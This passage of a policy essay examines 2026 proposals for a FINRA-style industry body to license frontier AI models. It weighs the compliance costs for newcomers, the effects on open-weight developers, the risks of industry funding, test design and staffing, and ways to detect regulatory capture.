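Much of the 2026 debate concerns a proposal modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, says he proposed a similar body for AI in April and that Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis published his own version in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Dave McCormick have also become more receptive to the idea, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

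| Proposal | Supporters | Opponents and critics |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing agency, 2023 | Altman, Blumenthal, Hawley | Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who accused the companies of seeking capture |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Bores | Leading the Future |
| FINRA-style body, 2026 | Hassabis, Google, Bessent, McCormick; praise from Altman and Elon Musk | Sacks, from August; Wilkins and Steele, if it replaced public oversight |
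| Joint slowdown with a competition-law waiver, 2026 | Amodei; Altman, Musk and Hassabis, for variations on it | Sacks |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Critics who think its emergency power too narrow |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic | thezvi and Mother Jones, as too weak |
| New public agency | Ramzanali and Lenhart | Sacks, who objects to approval before release |

Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that the heads of three rival companies endorsed versions of Amodei's waiver within hours. Such agreement among competitors would worry anyone who has studied cartels, but the race models would also predict it.

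Sacks changed his mind, or at least his emphasis. In July he said Hassabis's idea had merit and was better than direct government regulation, according to Fortune (2026). In August he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He complained that the body would answer to the government and approve models before release, so developers would wait while China moved ahead.

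Critics on the left fear instead that regulation will be too lax. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, argues that companies are using public anxiety to win more freedom to regulate themselves, and that AI safety needs democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Both fears could come true, because an industry-run body might demand expensive paperwork from newcomers and still be lenient with the members who fund it.

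### How much a newcomer would have to pay

Published estimates of compliance costs are small compared with the cost of training a leading model. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a new quality-management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost about $78 million. The highest compliance estimate, including a year's maintenance, is less than $500,000, which would be about 0.6% of GPT-4's computing cost. Newer models cost far more to train.

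The European figure is for products such as recruitment software, and frontier audits would cost more. Suppose a developer spends $25 million a year on compliance, made up of 50 staff at $400,000 each and $5 million for outside checks. The smallest developer that the FRONTIER Act counts as large spends $1 billion on AI over three years, so compliance would cost 7.5% of its yearly AI spending. The smallest "very large" developer spends ten times as much, so its share would be 0.75%.

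The critics are therefore right that a fixed cost weighs more on smaller companies, in this case ten times more. But a surcharge of 7.5% would rarely decide whether a company with that much money enters the market. The same fixed cost would be fatal to a start-up with a $10 million budget, which is why the exemptions matter. Cédric O, a co-founder of the French developer Mistral, warned while fighting the EU's AI Act that a heavy burden could kill a company of about 20 people.

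Evidence from other industries suggests a smaller difference. *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, from the newsletter Tech Trenches, cites a 2010 study that put the cost of federal regulation at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 people, 36% more than the $7,755 in firms with more than 500. The newsletter, which is critical of Hassabis's plan, acknowledges that other researchers dispute these figures.

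Waiting for approval could cost a newcomer more than the audit. A developer that spends $1 billion over three years and has no earlier model to sell spends about $27 million during a 30-day review. An established company earns money from its previous model in the meantime. A regulator could reduce this disadvantage by letting a newcomer reserve a test date before training ends, and by allowing the release of any model it hadn't assessed by the deadline. The second measure would also allow the release of an unsafe model if the regulator missed the deadline.

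The exemptions could shrink over time. Tech Trenches cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training methods become about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, an ability that costs $1 billion to reach today would cost about $37 million in three years, and a threshold based on ability would start to cover small developers. Tech Trenches raises the concern that incumbents would let this happen.

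A threshold based on computing would not tighten in this way. Officials could not lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, so incumbents would need a new act of Congress to extend its rules to smaller rivals.

### Developers who give their models away

For companies that publish a model's weights, the conditions on a release may matter far more than the cost of an audit. Nobody can withdraw weights that other people have downloaded, so a rule requiring every developer to be able to shut down its models would prevent open release even if compliance were free.

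The rule could have a sound purpose, since a dangerous model that nobody can recall is a greater threat than one its owner can switch off. But it would also remove the closed companies' cheapest competitors. Meta publishes capable models even though it is rich enough to pass any audit, and Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that the proposed rules would favour closed developers. Meta could also have commercial reasons for open release, such as weakening rivals that depend on selling access.

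A regulator could separate limiting danger from protecting incumbents by basing licence conditions on measured danger. It might test an open model after removing its safeguards, as a hostile user would, and allow publication if the model still wasn't dangerous. A closed company that wanted only to limit danger should accept that rule, and it would be harder to defend if it lobbied for shutdown requirements on models that had passed the test.

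Foreign models limit how much protection an American rule could give. Chinese developers also publish capable weights, and an American regulator can't recall them. If the regulator held back Meta's models, many users could download Chinese ones instead, so the closed companies would gain less. They would then have reason to ask for restrictions on foreign models as well, as Stigler's butter producers wanted the state to suppress margarine.

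### A regulator that the industry pays for

Hassabis's plan raises a different risk, that the leading companies would control the body that tests them. FINRA is the obvious precedent. According to the Cato Institute, FINRA and its predecessors drew on the industry to write rules and inspect firms, and could discipline or expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and reviews its rules. Firms need membership to sell securities to the public, but FINRA doesn't limit how many can join, so membership works as a safety licence.

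FINRA disciplines hundreds of individual brokers a year, but it seems to have been much more lenient with investment bankers. Tech Trenches reports that the law professor Andrew Tuch read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found that the regulator had sanctioned only 18 bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. Tuch called this a failure of self-regulation. Bankers could also have committed few offences, although that would be surprising for the years around a financial crisis.

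Public regulators have failed in similar ways. A review that FINRA commissioned in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned its staff about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's inspector general later found that SEC staff had suspected Stanford since 1997. The SEC was no quicker to stop him, even though it doesn't depend on voluntary payments from brokers.

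FINRA's membership fell from about 5,000 firms in 2007 to roughly 3,300 in 2024, which is some evidence that its rules burden small firms. But the financial crisis, mergers and electronic trading would have reduced the number of small brokers under any regulator, and nobody has established how much of the decline the rules caused.

#### Money

FINRA collected $958.8 million in regulatory fees from its members in 2024, an average of about $290,000 per firm. No single broker could leave it short of money by quitting. An AI body with a budget of $200 million and five equal contributors would get $40 million from each, so one company could threaten to withdraw a fifth of its income. Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. The threat would be most credible at the start, when participation would be voluntary.

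A compulsory levy would remove the threat, because a company would have to pay whether or not it liked the results. Congress could also fund the body from general taxation, as Tech Trenches recommends, though companies would then have reason to lobby the committees that set its budget. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests using money from outside the industry to pay for the standards that define a safe model, and having companies pay for shared testing equipment. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before 2008.

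#### Tests

Under Hassabis's plan, the body would develop its first tests in consultation with the leading companies and write its own secret tests only "eventually". A company that helps write a test can prepare for it, and may suggest questions that suit its own methods. But these companies know more than anyone about how frontier models fail. A regulator could ask them about possible dangers and keep the test questions secret from the start, as an examination board does with teachers.

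#### Staff

Few people can test frontier models well, and most of them work for the companies that build them. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* defends industry funding partly because the regulatory body could then pay market wages instead of being bound by government salary limits. It also argues that any regulatory scheme risks capture, and that a formal body would at least replace opaque lobbying with a public process. Better pay would help, but examiners might still hope to work for the companies later. A two-year ban on such moves would reduce that temptation but also deter some of the best candidates.

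FINRA requires public members to outnumber industry members on its board. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations warn of "composition drift", in which the public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Rules on who counts as a public member would therefore need to cover what people own and who funds their employers. Evaluators would need similar rules. Sacks says METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. Some early Anthropic investors do fund AI safety groups, but someone who sincerely feared AI might well invest in Anthropic and fund such groups. A regulator can require independence without deciding whether the funders are motivated by sincere concern or self-interest.

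#### How far to trust such a body

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues for trying a self-regulator anyway. It acknowledges that the newspaper had published a call to abolish such bodies a year earlier because they were opaque and unaccountable, but concludes that AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rulemaking. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would give self-regulators a narrow role within public oversight. The Stanford case supports Steele's caution about self-regulators but gives little reason to think public agencies are much safer. On that evidence, it would be sensible to let specialists run the tests and leave decisions about release to officials who have to publish their reasons.

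Outsiders would still need a way to notice capture early. ProMarket points out that there is no agreed measure of it, and not enough unbiased auditors to apply one. An AI regulator could make capture easier to detect by publishing how long each developer waited for a licence, its test results and whether its model was open or closed. If newcomers regularly waited twice as long as Anthropic with the same test results, Sacks would have much better evidence of capture than a company's support for a bill.
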